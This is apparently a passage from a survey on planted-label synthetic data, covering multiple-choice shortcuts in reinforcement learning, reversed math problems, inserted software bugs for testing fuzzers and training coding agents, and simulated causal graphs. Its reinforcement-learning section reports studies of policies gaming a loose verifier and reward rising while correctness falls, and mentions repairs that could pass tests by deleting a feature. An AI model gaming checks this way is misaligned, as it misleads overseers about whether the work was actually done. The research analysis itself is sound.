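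The gap is a doubtful measure, however, because GPT-5 wrote the unparaphrased distractor, and in the original training data GPT-5's wording always marks a wrong answer. A policy that had learned this would avoid the distractor, so its accuracy would rise instead of falling. If the policy trained on original questions relied on their style, paraphrasing should lower its accuracy more than the other policy's. In the first two columns, its accuracy fell 7.1 points and the other's fell 6.6, so there is again no clear sign of a shortcut.

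The larger problem is that neither policy had learned much. Guessing among four options would score 25%, and both policies scored below that on the two altered forms. On the original mathematics questions, they got 15% and 17% right. Xin limited answers to 16 tokens and switched off the model's reasoning mode, which left almost no room to work anything out. Training lasted 60 steps with a batch size of eight, so each policy saw at most 480 questions. Xin trained each policy only once, so we don't know how much the gaps would vary between runs.

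The experiment is therefore weak evidence that policies ignore style, and Xin says longer training might give a different result. But it rests on a useful distinction between artifacts that a classifier can be trained to detect and artifacts that a policy trained for reward learns to exploit. Whether a policy exploits an artifact depends on how much reward the artifact brings and how easily the policy could earn the same reward in other ways.

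### Weak distractors, answer positions and incomplete checks

Guo and colleagues found stronger signs of exploitation when a question's distractors are weak. They cut ten-option questions down to the right answer and one distractor, then trained policies on them. They measured a distractor's strength by how often a model chose it when answering wrongly. The table gives accuracy on ten-option questions after training, for runs that used each policy's own errors to pick the weakest and strongest distractors.

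| Distractor kept | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Random | 46.7% | 52.4% |
| Strongest | 47.0% | 53.2% |

With the weakest distractors, the policies soon solved many training questions on every attempt, and their answers became shorter. This is consistent with the policies learning to reject obviously wrong options and then stop reasoning. The lower scores alone do not prove this, because easy questions also produce few wrong answers to learn from, which could lower scores too.

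More direct evidence comes from responses that DeepSeek-V3.1 judged and people then verified. In the sample for the original medical questions, 26% of responses chose the right option despite flawed reasoning. After Guo and colleagues replaced weak distractors with wrong options that the answering model chose more often, the share was 11%. Training on the revised questions gave average medical scores 1.7 and 2.5 points higher than training on the originals.

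The position of the right answer is another possible shortcut. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten language models write questions with four options. Llama models often put the right answer first, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it second, and Gemini models tended to put it second or third. Almost all the models put it last too rarely. A policy trained on such questions could earn extra reward by choosing one letter more often, but Tang and colleagues did not train one, so their study does not show that policies exploit this bias. Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by shuffling the options.

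The clearest case of exploitation involves a verifier (the program that marks answers) that checks too little. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples. One verifier checked only whether the answer labelled each example correctly, which a model can do without finding a general rule. A stricter verifier also checked whether the answer still worked after the examples were renamed.

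Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model that differed only in the verifier. The copy trained with the looser verifier increasingly earned rewards for answers that the stricter one would reject, while the other copy gave almost none. The model probably learned this shortcut because it can earn the full reward on any problem of this kind, whereas guessing from an option's style improves the odds only slightly. The experiment covers one family of logic tasks, so the effect may be larger or smaller on others.

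Researchers disagree about how often RLVR has this effect. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts. One is that training is robust to wrongly accepted answers and any exploitation was already present in the base model, and the other is that training amplifies exploitation. A rising reward is not evidence for either account, because *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that reward can rise while correctness falls. It also proves, for the setting it studies, that even the complete training record does not help to detect wrongly accepted answers, so someone has to check a sample of the responses by other means.

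### Giving the old answer and asking for an old input

For mathematics problems that already have answers, there is a way to make new ones without relying on distractors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, take a number out of the problem, state the old answer as a fact, and ask for the missing number. Consider this problem:

*Pencils cost $3 each. Mia buys 4 and pays with a $20 note. How much change does she get?*

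The answer is $8. Removing the 4 gives a new problem:

*Pencils cost $3 each. Mia buys some, pays with a $20 note and gets $8 in change. How many did she buy?*

The new answer is 4.

The inversion can fail if several inputs lead to the same output. Suppose the original question is how many full boxes of six someone can pack from 20 eggs. The answer is three, but it would be the same for any number of eggs from 18 to 23. The wording can also give the answer away, as when a question about how many people must sit apart also lists their names.

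Zhao and colleagues therefore have Gemini-3-Flash write the reversed problem and then try to solve it. They keep a problem only if Gemini finds no leak and no second answer, and its solution matches the missing number. Otherwise, they try again. Between 93% and 100% of the problems in each of six benchmarks eventually passed. The check catches many bad problems, but it also discards valid problems that Gemini cannot solve, a limitation it shares with forward generation.

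### Results on paired problems

Zhao and colleagues tested 20 models on each reversed problem and its original, and found no general rise or fall in accuracy. The table shows four of the models' scores in percent, first on the original problems and then on the reversed ones.

| Model | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | AgentCoMa (arithmetic and common sense) | AIME 2025 (competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
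| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96.6 / 96.5 | 75.0 / 60.5 | 41.8 / 28.9 |
| Gemma3-27B | 95.0 / 96.1 | 59.8 / 56.1 | 16.4 / 43.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 52.1 / 41.4 | 15.2 / 14.2 | 0.4 / 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.4 / 95.6 | 61.0 / 54.3 | 4.6 / 36.8 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the large gains on AIME partly to low starting scores and the small number of problems. Another possible reason is that AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, while a number taken from the problem's text is often small and easier to guess.

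Average accuracy can stay similar even when results on individual problems change a lot. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, average accuracy across the models rose from 51.7% to 53.9%, but in 13.5% of cases a model solved the original and failed the reversed version. Models from the same family tended to fail on the same problems.

Models gave the original problem's answer to the reversed problem in 2.9% of responses on MATH-500 and 1.4% on GSM8K, but only 0.4% on AIME 2025 and 0.2% on AgentCoMa, which are newer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised answers to the older problems. But the reversed problem states the original answer, so a model could also copy it from there by mistake. When the researchers added the new question to the original text without rewriting it, the rate on GSM8K rose to 5.7%, which suggests that mistaken copying explains at least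 some of the cases.

### Training on reversed problems

Zhao and colleagues also used reversed problems for RLVR. They trained four small models on 1,000 GSM8K problems together with their reversed versions, and compared them with models trained on the same 1,000 problems twice. They report that the reversed problems gave the better result in 17 of 24 comparisons across the four models and six benchmarks. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-3B scored 48.5% with reversed problems and 46.2% with duplicates. On GSM8K, three of the four models did slightly better with duplicates.

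Many of the differences are small, and the scores for both kinds of training are probably too high because Zhao and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each benchmark using that same benchmark. The comparison also cannot show that inversion itself helps. Repeating old problems adds nothing new to learn from, so a thousand ordinary new problems might have helped just as much.

### Writing the problem from its code

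In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a program instead of an existing answer. Dynamic programming is a method for planning a series of decisions, such as how much stock to order each month. The researchers took 91 solved textbook problems, changed numbers in the solution code, such as costs or the length of the plan, and ran the code to get new answers. GPT-4o then wrote a word problem to fit each program.

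The answer is correct for the code, but the word problem may not match the code. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a warehouse has an "end-of-period capacity" of three units and sells at least one unit per period, so it can hold four at the start. Shortening this to "capacity" would change the problem and make the stored answer wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o solve each word problem without seeing the original code, and accepted the problem if the answers agreed. If the answers differed, GPT-4o could compare its code with the original and revise its reasoning, up to six times.

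Zhou and colleagues also generated problems forwards, by having GPT-4o write a new problem and then solve it. These solutions were less reliable, but the problems could have new structures, whereas every backward problem kept the structure of one of the 91 originals. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small datasets, backward data worked best. As the datasets grew, the benefit of backward data levelled off while forward data kept improving the model, and an equal mixture of the two gave the best results.

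## Bugs inserted into software to train and test bug finders

Nobody can list every bug in a real program, so a developer testing a bug-finding tool cannot count the bugs it missed. Inserting known bugs lets the developer count the misses, but only among the inserted bugs.

### Estimating how many bugs remain

In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed using inserted bugs to estimate how many others a program contains. In this method, known as error seeding, one person adds ("seeds") bugs and other people test the program without knowing where they are. Suppose the testers find 20 of 100 seeded bugs, along with 10 native bugs that the original programmers left by mistake. They have found a fifth of the seeded bugs. If they have also found a fifth of the native ones, the program had 50 native bugs and 40 remain. In general, finding s of S seeded bugs and n native ones gives an estimate of

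n × S / s.

The estimate assumes that seeded and native bugs are equally easy to find. If seeded bugs are twice as easy to find, testers who found 20% of them found only 10% of the native ones, so the program had 100 native bugs and 90 remain. If seeded bugs are k times as easy, the true number is k times the estimate. The testers cannot work out k from their results, because 50 native bugs with k = 1 and 100 with k = 2 give the same expected counts.

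Chance adds a smaller error. With 50 native bugs and a one-in-five chance of finding each, the number found would typically differ from 10 by about 3, and the number of seeded bugs found from 20 by about 4. Together, these variations give the estimate of 50 a standard error of about 17. Seeding more bugs reduces this error but does not change k.

Developers can still rank tools correctly using inserted bugs that are easier to find than real ones, if the bugs are easier for every tool to the same degree. The ranking becomes misleading if the way the bugs were made helps some tools more than others.

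### Automatic insertion with LAVA

Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016), in *LAVA*, automated the insertion of memory bugs into programs written in C. Their system works as follows.

1. It runs the program on an ordinary input file and tracks where each byte of the file goes.
2. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, so that changing them would not send the program down a different path.
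3. It looks for a later point in the run where a wrong number could make the program read or write outside its own memory.
4. It adds code that brings the unused bytes to that point and uses them there, but only if they equal a chosen constant.
5. It compiles the program, writes the constant into the input file, and checks that the program crashes.

In one example, the program copies data to a memory address d, and b stands for four unused bytes of the input. LAVA changes the address to

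d + (b = "lava") × b,

where the comparison counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. For almost every input the address is still d, and the program behaves as before. If the four bytes spell "lava", the address moves by about 1.8 billion and the program writes where it should not.

The altered input file is the bug's certificate. Step 5 is necessary because many insertions fail. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tried 2,000 potential bugs in each of four programs, and between 9.6% and 53.2% worked, depending on the program. By extrapolation, LAVA could insert almost 400,000 working bugs across the four programs. However, LAVA inserts only one broad type of bug, and its developers doubted that it could ever produce logic errors or cryptographic flaws.

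LAVA sometimes added bugs that its developers had not intended, and the tools being tested found some of them. The developers had to remove the unintended bugs and run the tests again. They measured only how many inserted bugs each tool missed, not how often it raised a false alarm. A false alarm is easy to recognise if the tool must supply an input that triggers the bug. If the tool only points to a suspicious line, someone has to examine the code, because the line may contain a real bug that was not inserted.

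### Early scores and the comparison that guarded each bug

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues created a collection called LAVA-M by putting 2,265 bugs into four small Unix programs, then ran two unnamed tools on each program for five hours. One was a fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and keeps those that reach new code. The other used symbolic execution, which treats the input as a set of unknowns and uses a solver to find values that make the program follow a particular path.

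| Program | Found by fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution | Found by either | Inserted bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| who | 0 | 18 | 18 | 2,136 |
| md5sum | 2 | 0 | 2 | 57 |
| base64 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 44 |
| uniq | 7 | 0 | 7 | 28 |
| All four | 16 | 27 | 41 | 2,265 |

The overall rate of 1.8% mostly reflects the program `who`, which contained 94% of the bugs. In the other three programs, the tools together found 23 of 129 bugs, or 18%. Many of the 2,136 bugs in `who` corrupted memory at the same point in the code as other bugs, and the symbolic tool could find only one bug per point, so they were not all separate challenges.

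The main obstacle for the fuzzer was the comparison that guards each bug. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, and only one of them triggers the bug. In a separate test on the program `file`, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues varied how many values would trigger each bug. The fuzzer found none of the 12 bugs with a single triggering value, but 79% of the 14 bugs with about two million.

Later tools did much better by handling this comparison. One method splits it into four comparisons of one byte each. When the fuzzer guesses a byte correctly, the program reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and moves to the next byte. At the right position in the file, this takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses instead of 4.3 billion. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had pointed out that byte-by-byte comparisons would make the bugs easier to find.

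Another method is to collect all the constants in the compiled program, which include the one that triggers the bug, into a dictionary that the fuzzer pastes into its inputs. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, tested this with AFL, a widely used fuzzer. AFL found 15 of 861 inserted bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) mentions experiments by LAVA's developers in which relatively simple techniques found all the LAVA-M bugs.

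Dictionaries also help on ordinary programs, because many file formats contain fixed markers. But a gain from 15 bugs to 655 is possible only because so many of the bugs require a constant that anyone can read from the program. The guard is there because of how the bugs were made, and a high score on such bugs may show little more than that a tool can get past it.

To make triggering harder, Bundt and colleagues added bugs that depend on three values from the input, for example through the condition xy − z = C. With C = 50, the intended solution might be 7 × 8 − 6, but 50 × 1 − 0 also works and needs only the constant and two trivial values. Several fuzzers found such simplifications, so the new bugs were often little harder to trigger than the old ones.

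### Natural bugs in the same programs

Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on LAVA-M and on 16 programs from Rode0day, a bug-finding competition that uses mostly LAVA bugs. The experiments took more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the competition programs also contained natural bugs that others had publicly reported.

| Program | Inserted bugs found | Known natural bugs found |
|---|---|---|
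| file | 72 of 72 | 0 of 4 |
| sqlite | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |
| tcpdump | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |
| Total | 155 of 204 | 0 of 50 |

Mills's formula would estimate from these counts that the programs had no native bugs at all, when they had at least 50.

The test was somewhat unfair to the fuzzers. Most of the natural bugs corrupt memory without an obvious crash, and detecting them requires a checking tool that Bundt and colleagues did not switch on. At least 17 of the tcpdump bugs also need command-line options that the experiments never used, so no input file could have triggered them. The fuzzers also missed two bugs in the file utility that neither problem affected. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found bugs in file. They found three of its four bugs across all runs, but never more than one in a single 24-hour run.

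The inserted bugs were also easier to reach than the natural ones. Bundt and colleagues mapped the code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour, and 172 of the 204 inserted bugs, including all of those in the program file, lay at most one step outside it. To reach the two natural bugs in file that crash without the checking tool, a fuzzer had to pass through at least two functions outside that code. In sqlite, no fuzzer ever reached about a third of the code that runs when the known natural bugs are triggered.

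This bias comes from the same step that makes the labels reliable. LAVA can supply a working trigger for each bug because it inserts the bug along a path that the program has just taken on a real input. An inserter could instead put bugs in code that no known input reaches, but some of those bugs might be impossible to trigger, which would make their labels wrong. Bundt and colleagues suggest using program analysis to find paths to more remote code. They warn that fuzzers use the same kinds of analysis, so the bugs might again suit particular tools.

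The inserted bugs were easier to find than the natural ones partly because developers had fuzzed `file` continuously for years, which had already removed most of the easy natural bugs. Newly written code would have more easy bugs, so inserted bugs might resemble the natural ones more closely. The ratio k in Mills's estimate therefore depends on how much testing a program has already had.

In the experiments, fuzzers differed in how many inserted bugs they found. For example, QSYM, which combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, found the most bugs in 10 of the 16 competition programs. The experiments could not show whether the same ranking holds for natural bugs, because no fuzzer found any.

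### Training a critic on bugs that people insert

Fuzzers find bugs that crash a program, but a program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. Reviewers look for such mistakes by reading the code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a language model to review code produced by ChatGPT. In one example, a function should open only files inside the folder "/safedir", but it checks only whether the file's path starts with those characters, so it also accepts files in "/safedir2". The model quotes the faulty line and explains the problem.

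The training data came mainly from a process they call tampering.

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and edits it to insert subtle bugs.
2. The contractor describes each bug as if reporting it in a code review, and checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks three model-written reviews alongside their own description of the bugs.
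4. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then trains the critic, called CriticGPT, to write reviews that the reward model scores highly.

Without a known bug to look for, contractors often disagreed about which review was better, and they could easily overlook a serious problem that every review had missed. They agreed more often when asked whether a review mentioned one particular bug, which is a much simpler question. Critics trained without any tampered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to an automated evaluation by GPT-4.

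McAleese and colleagues also tested whether the tampering left artifacts by training classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models did poorly, so the edits left no obvious signs. Larger models did better, but they may have detected the bugs themselves rather than signs of editing.

### Scores on inserted and natural bugs

For code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time. The models also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. But those reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

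On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. These bugs were mistakes in ChatGPT's code that a contractor had already noticed during ordinary rating work, so they were easier for people to spot than the inserted ones. They were also less severe on average. In the fuzzing experiments, by contrast, the natural bugs were harder. The smaller preference for CriticGPT may result from people writing better reviews of easier bugs, so it does not by itself show that the critic did worse on natural ones.

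CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, which is more direct evidence that the training data shaped what it reported. Without an additional search step, its reviews of natural bugs could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to more cautious reviews and less training compute. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT was better on natural bugs too.

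CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than ChatGPT but many more than people did. These included invented bugs and trivial complaints, and McAleese and colleagues describe the absolute rate as still quite high. Longer reviews caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. The search step makes this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 candidate reviews and choosing one based on its predicted quality and a bonus for length. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews raised fewer false alarms than the model alone and produced more complete reviews than unaided contractors.

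As with LAVA, the inserted bugs could not settle which other complaints were false alarms, so contractors had to judge those themselves.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. Contractors who reviewed answers in which the critic had reported a problem, with its help, found a serious problem in 24% of them. A second contractor without a critic gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and the critic's review could have swayed the contractor.

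In another experiment, contractors judged which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, and tests supplied the label. An early critic did not help them significantly. The main results also come from short pieces of code, so they provide little evidence about bugs that span several files.

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, because inserted bugs differ from a model's usual mistakes. Later work has used models to insert bugs for a different purpose, to train coding agents to repair them.

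### Breaking working code to train coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can search and edit a software project's files and run its programs. Developers often test agents on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real problems that users reported in 12 Python projects. An agent solves a problem if the project's tests pass after the agent's repair. Collecting similar problems for training is slow because each one needs a reported bug, a repair, suitable tests and a working installation of an old version of the project.

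In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) first installed 128 projects whose tests mostly passed, then broke the code in various ways. They kept a change only if it made at least one passing test fail. The original code is then a known repair, and the failing tests can be used to grade any other repair an agent proposes. A language model wrote a bug report for the agent to work from. This produced 50,137 problems for about $1,360, not counting some 20 hours of human work.

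Requiring a failed test ensures that something is broken, but it also limits the inserted bugs to those that the project's existing tests detect. Many real bugs reach users because the existing tests missed them, and developers add a test for them only when fixing them.

To train an agent, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt thousands of the problems and used 5,016 of its successful attempts as examples. Training on these examples raised the share of SWE-bench Verified that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved from 6.8% to 40.2%, the best result for an open model at the time.

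They also compared four kinds of bug by training a smaller model on 507 successful attempts for each.

| How the bug was made | Changes that broke a test | Real problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| A model undoes a past change to the project | 33.8% | 9.2% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 8.8% |
| A program makes mechanical edits, such as changing an operator | 40.2% | 8.6% |
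| A model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 5.7% |

The margins of error are between 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the first three are practically tied. Of the four methods, asking a model for a bug was the most reliable way to break a test but gave the least useful training data. In a separate comparison of four datasets of increasing difficulty, the trained models solved 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% of the real problems, so training on harder problems was not clearly better.

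The wording of the bug report can also teach a model to skip a useful step. When the report included one of the failing tests, Claude solved more of the training problems, but the model trained on its attempts tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of the 500 real problems, compared with 379 for a model trained on ordinary reports.

### Bugs made by accident

If bug finders learn little from bugs made on request, an alternative is to collect the mistakes a model makes while doing another task. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to add a new feature to a project without breaking what already worked. Whenever an existing test failed afterwards, they recorded the result as a bug. For comparison, they also had the agent insert bugs on purpose. The table shows the percentage of each kind of bug that three models repaired.

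| Source of the bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real changes, reversed (R2E-Gym) | 63.5 | 68.7 | 32.8 |
| SWE-smith | 65.9 | 77.5 | 29.4 |
| Agent inserts a bug on purpose | 54.6 | 67.8 | 13.4 |
| Agent adds a feature | 41.4 | 53.4 | 18.5 |

The accidental bugs were the hardest for Claude and GPT-5, though not for GPT-4o. When a language model sorted the bugs by type, the accidental ones had a mix of types similar to that of real bugs, while SWE-smith's were mostly errors in logic and conditions.

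The accidental bugs were less realistic in size. Each came with changes to 4.2 files and about 416 added lines on average, because the change included the whole new feature. Repairs in SWE-bench Verified touch 1.2 files and add about six lines. These figures are not quite comparable, since the repair of an accidental bug may itself be short. But the failing tests passed before the agent added the feature, so a repair could take a shortcut and pass them again by deleting the feature.

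Sonwane and colleagues report that training on accidental bugs gave 2% better results than training on deliberate ones, with about half as many examples. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs solved 52.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and training on all their datasets together raised this to 54.6%.

The comparison does not show that intention explains the difference, since the accidental bugs were also larger, harder and more varied. *SWE-smith* supports the idea only in part. A model that rewrote a function without being asked for a bug produced better training data than one that inserted bugs on request (8.8% and 5.7%), but mechanical edits, which are deliberate, did almost as well as rewriting. *SWE-Synth* (2025) also has models rewrite parts of a program and uses tests to select the versions that fail. It reports that adding more of this data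 improves repair models in the same way as adding real data.

### Inserting and repairing in the same model

A fixed set of bugs becomes less useful for training as the agent improves. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train one model both to insert bugs into a project and to repair them, so the bugs can change as the model gets better at repairing them. Training the model on both tasks worked better than training it only to repair bugs from earlier rounds.

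The instructions for inserting bugs mattered here too. When simply asked to insert bugs, the model made superficial one-line changes and learned little from them. This agrees with the low score for requested bugs in *SWE-smith*, where the typical change was three lines long.

*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) creates new bugs from developers' past repairs. When judges compared bugs from its two versions with other bugs, they considered the *SWE-at-Scale* bugs more likely to occur in real development in 55.9% and 61.2% of cases. This is a modest advantage over an even split, and a bug that looks more natural is not necessarily better for training.

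## Causal graphs recovered from simulated data

Causal discovery means working out from data which variables influence which. A biologist might measure eleven proteins in hundreds of cells and ask which proteins activate which others. Experiments that change one variable at a time can answer this, but they may be expensive, unethical or impossible, so researchers want methods that work from observation alone. Nobody knows the full causal graph for most real systems. To test a method, researchers therefore choose a graph, simulate data from it and score the method on how well it recovers the graph.

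The graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. Data alone may not reveal every arrow's direction. In both X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z, all three variables are correlated, and once we know Y, also knowing X doesn't help predict Z. If the relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the two chains can produce exactly the same data. X → Y ← Z leaves X and Z uncorrelated, so the data can reveal its directions. Graphs that imply the same pattern of independence form an equivalence class, and without further assumptions a method can only find the class.

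### A simulation that reveals the order

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, set out the usual procedure.

1. Put the variables in a random order and draw random arrows, always from an earlier variable to a later one.
2. Choose how much noise each variable gets.
3. Draw a weight for each arrow, often between 0.5 and 2 in size, with either sign.
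4. Compute each variable as the weighted sum of its causes plus its own noise.

The graph is a planted solution, so the label is certainly correct. But the data can reveal it. Suppose X is pure noise with variance 1, and

Y = 2X + noise, Z = 2Y + noise,

where each noise term also has variance 1. Doubling a variable multiplies its variance by four, so Y has variance 4 × 1 + 1 = 5 and Z has 4 × 5 + 1 = 21. Sorting the variables by variance gives X, Y, Z, which is the causal order. An ordinary regression then finds the arrows. When we predict Z from X and Y, the coefficient of X is close to zero, so the only arrow into Z comes from Y. Like the majority vote on satisfiability formulas, this is a simple rule that recovers a planted answer.

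Sorting can fail when a weight is small. If Z were 0.5Y + noise, its variance would be 2.25, less than that of Y. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) calculated how often an effect has more variance than its direct cause under common choices of weights and noise. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, the kind described above.) The effect has more variance at least two-thirds of the time, and more than 93% of the time if the cause has no causes of its own.

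### Varsortability and the sorting baseline

They call the agreement between the two orders varsortability, defined as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting half. The example has three paths (X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z), and variance rises along all of them, so its varsortability is 1. If Y were recorded in units ten times as large, its variance would be 0.05, so variance would fall from X to Y and varsortability would be 2/3. A value of 0.5 means that variance gives no information about the causal order. In the 2021 simulations, average varsortability was above 0.94 for linear data and above 0.71 for common kinds of non-linear data.

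To measure how well a method could do with this cue alone, Reisach and colleagues wrote a baseline called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on those before it, with a penalty that removes weak arrows. On the raw data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods that adjust all the arrows at once by gradient descent.

They then standardised the data, rescaling every variable to variance 1. NOTEARS did far worse, as did the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise in all variables. The baseline now did no better than a random order. The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise improved, but it still recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class.

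Sorting by variance also worked on non-linear data, even without the regression. The researchers drew an arrow from each variable to every variable with higher variance, then counted the pairs of variables for which the resulting graph would give a wrong estimate of an intervention's effect. Across four kinds of graph, the average number of such pairs was between 1.9 and 25.2, compared with 22.3 to 63.1 for a random order.

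The cue persists in recent benchmarks. *Composable Causality* (2026) measures an average varsortability of 0.93 in its own simulated time series. It scores methods by F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. On raw data, the sorting baseline reached an F1 of 0.93, and DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series, reached 0.99. Methods that ignore the scale of the variables had identical scores before and after standardisation.

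### Why rescaling changes the result

NOTEARS looks for the graph with the smallest total squared error, which favours arrows towards higher variance. In the example, the arrow X → Y leaves X without a predictor, so its full variance of 1 counts as error. The noise in Y adds another 1, for a total of 2. With the arrow Y → X, the full variance of Y counts as error, which is 5. Y predicts 80% of the variance of X, so X adds 0.2, for a total of 5.2, and the correct arrow has the smaller error. After standardisation, both totals are 1.2 and the data no longer favour either direction. Without standardisation, measuring X in units ten times as small would change the totals to 101 and 25, and the wrong arrow would have the smaller error.

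*Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023) disputes that varsortability explains the success of these methods. Lohse and Wahl (2024), in *Sortability of Time Series Data*, summarise its argument that such methods can fail even when varsortability is high, and that standardisation also breaks NOTEARS's assumption of equal noise variances. In the example, the noise variances after rescaling are 1 for X, 0.2 for Y and 0.048 for Z, so NOTEARS should not have been expected to work on such data.

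Some experimental evidence supports this objection. Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, varied the noise while keeping the variances of the raw data, so varsortability stayed at about 0.99. NOTEARS's performance still changed with the noise, so the loss of the variance cue is probably not the only reason for its drop. On either explanation, a high score on raw simulated data is weak evidence of how well a method will perform on data whose units are arbitrary.

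### A cue that survives rescaling

Standardising removes the differences in variance but leaves the correlations unchanged. In the example, the correlation is 0.89 between X and Y and 0.98 between Y and Z. Correlations tend to rise along the causal order because noise of a fixed size makes up a smaller share of the variance as the variance grows. Someone who knows how the data were made can use this to guess the direction of a chain, even though both directions imply the same independence pattern.

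In 2023, Reisach and colleagues turned this into a general sorting rule. Sorting by the share of each variable's variance that its causes explain would require knowing the causes, so they instead used R², the share that a regression on all the other variables explains. R²-sortability is defined like varsortability, with R² in place of variance.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 5 | 21 |
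| Variance after standardisation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share explained by causes | 0% | 80% | 95.2% |
| R² from all other variables | 80% | 96% | 95.2% |

The last row shows that R² is an imperfect substitute. Y can be predicted from neighbours on both sides but Z from only one, so sorting by R² swaps them and R²-sortability is 2/3. If the chain continued with the same weights and noise, only its last two variables would swap.

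The researchers tested the rule on standardised data from a thousand random graphs with 20 variables each. Many had an R²-sortability well above 0.5. On graphs with arrows spread evenly at random, sorting by R² and then regressing beat using a random order whenever R²-sortability exceeded 0.5. When R²-sortability was near 1, it beat PC, a standard method based on independence tests, and matched or exceeded FGES, a standard search method. On scale-free graphs, in which a few variables have many neighbours, it beat both methods at all but the lowest R²-sortability values.

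The cue comes largely from the weights. The researchers proved that if the average logarithm of the weights' absolute values is above zero, variance grows without limit along a chain and R² approaches 1. Weights between 0.5 and 2 meet this condition. The data also become unrealistic because noise almost disappears. If the example continued to a tenth variable, that variable's own noise would account for about three millionths of its variance.

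### Simulators that remove both cues

Ormaniec and colleagues' internally standardised models change one step of the simulation by rescaling each variable to variance 1 before using it to compute the next. In the example, Y still starts with variance 5, but the simulator divides it by √5 before computing Z, so Z also has variance 5 before its own rescaling. Noise then makes up a fifth of the variance of both Y and Z, and the X–Y and Y–Z correlations are both 0.89. R² is 80% for X, 88.9% for Y and 80% for Z. We can therefore use R² to identify Y as the middle variable, but not to tell whether X or Z comes first, and R²-sortability is exactly 0.5.

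A more general proof covers linear models with Gaussian noise of equal variance, on graphs with no cycles even when arrow directions are ignored. With internal standardisation, knowing the weights does not help identify any arrow directions beyond the equivalence class. If the simulator standardises only at the end and all weights are larger than 1, then in each connected group of edges whose directions independence relations leave undetermined, all but at most one of the directions can be identified from the data.

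A structural causal model (SCM) is a causal graph together with the rules for computing each variable. In *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) argue that in a realistic simulator, a variable's variance should not depend on its place in the graph, because researchers decide where the graph begins. If a researcher leaves X out of the example, Y and Z still have variances 5 and 21. But a new simulation of Y → Z with the same weight and noise would give them variances 1 and 5, even though the real system would be the same.

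Herman and colleagues' generator gives every variable a variance of 1 and splits it randomly between the variable's causes and its noise. On average, noise makes up two-thirds of the variance when there is one cause and one-third when there are four uncorrelated causes. They consider this realistic because a model that includes more causes should leave less variance unexplained. A mild R² pattern remains, in the opposite direction to the usual one. A variable with many effects is easy to predict from them because their separate noises partly cancel out, while a variable with many causes still has its own noise, which no cause can predict. Herman and colleagues argue that real data should also have this pattern.

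Each way of removing the cues has a cost.

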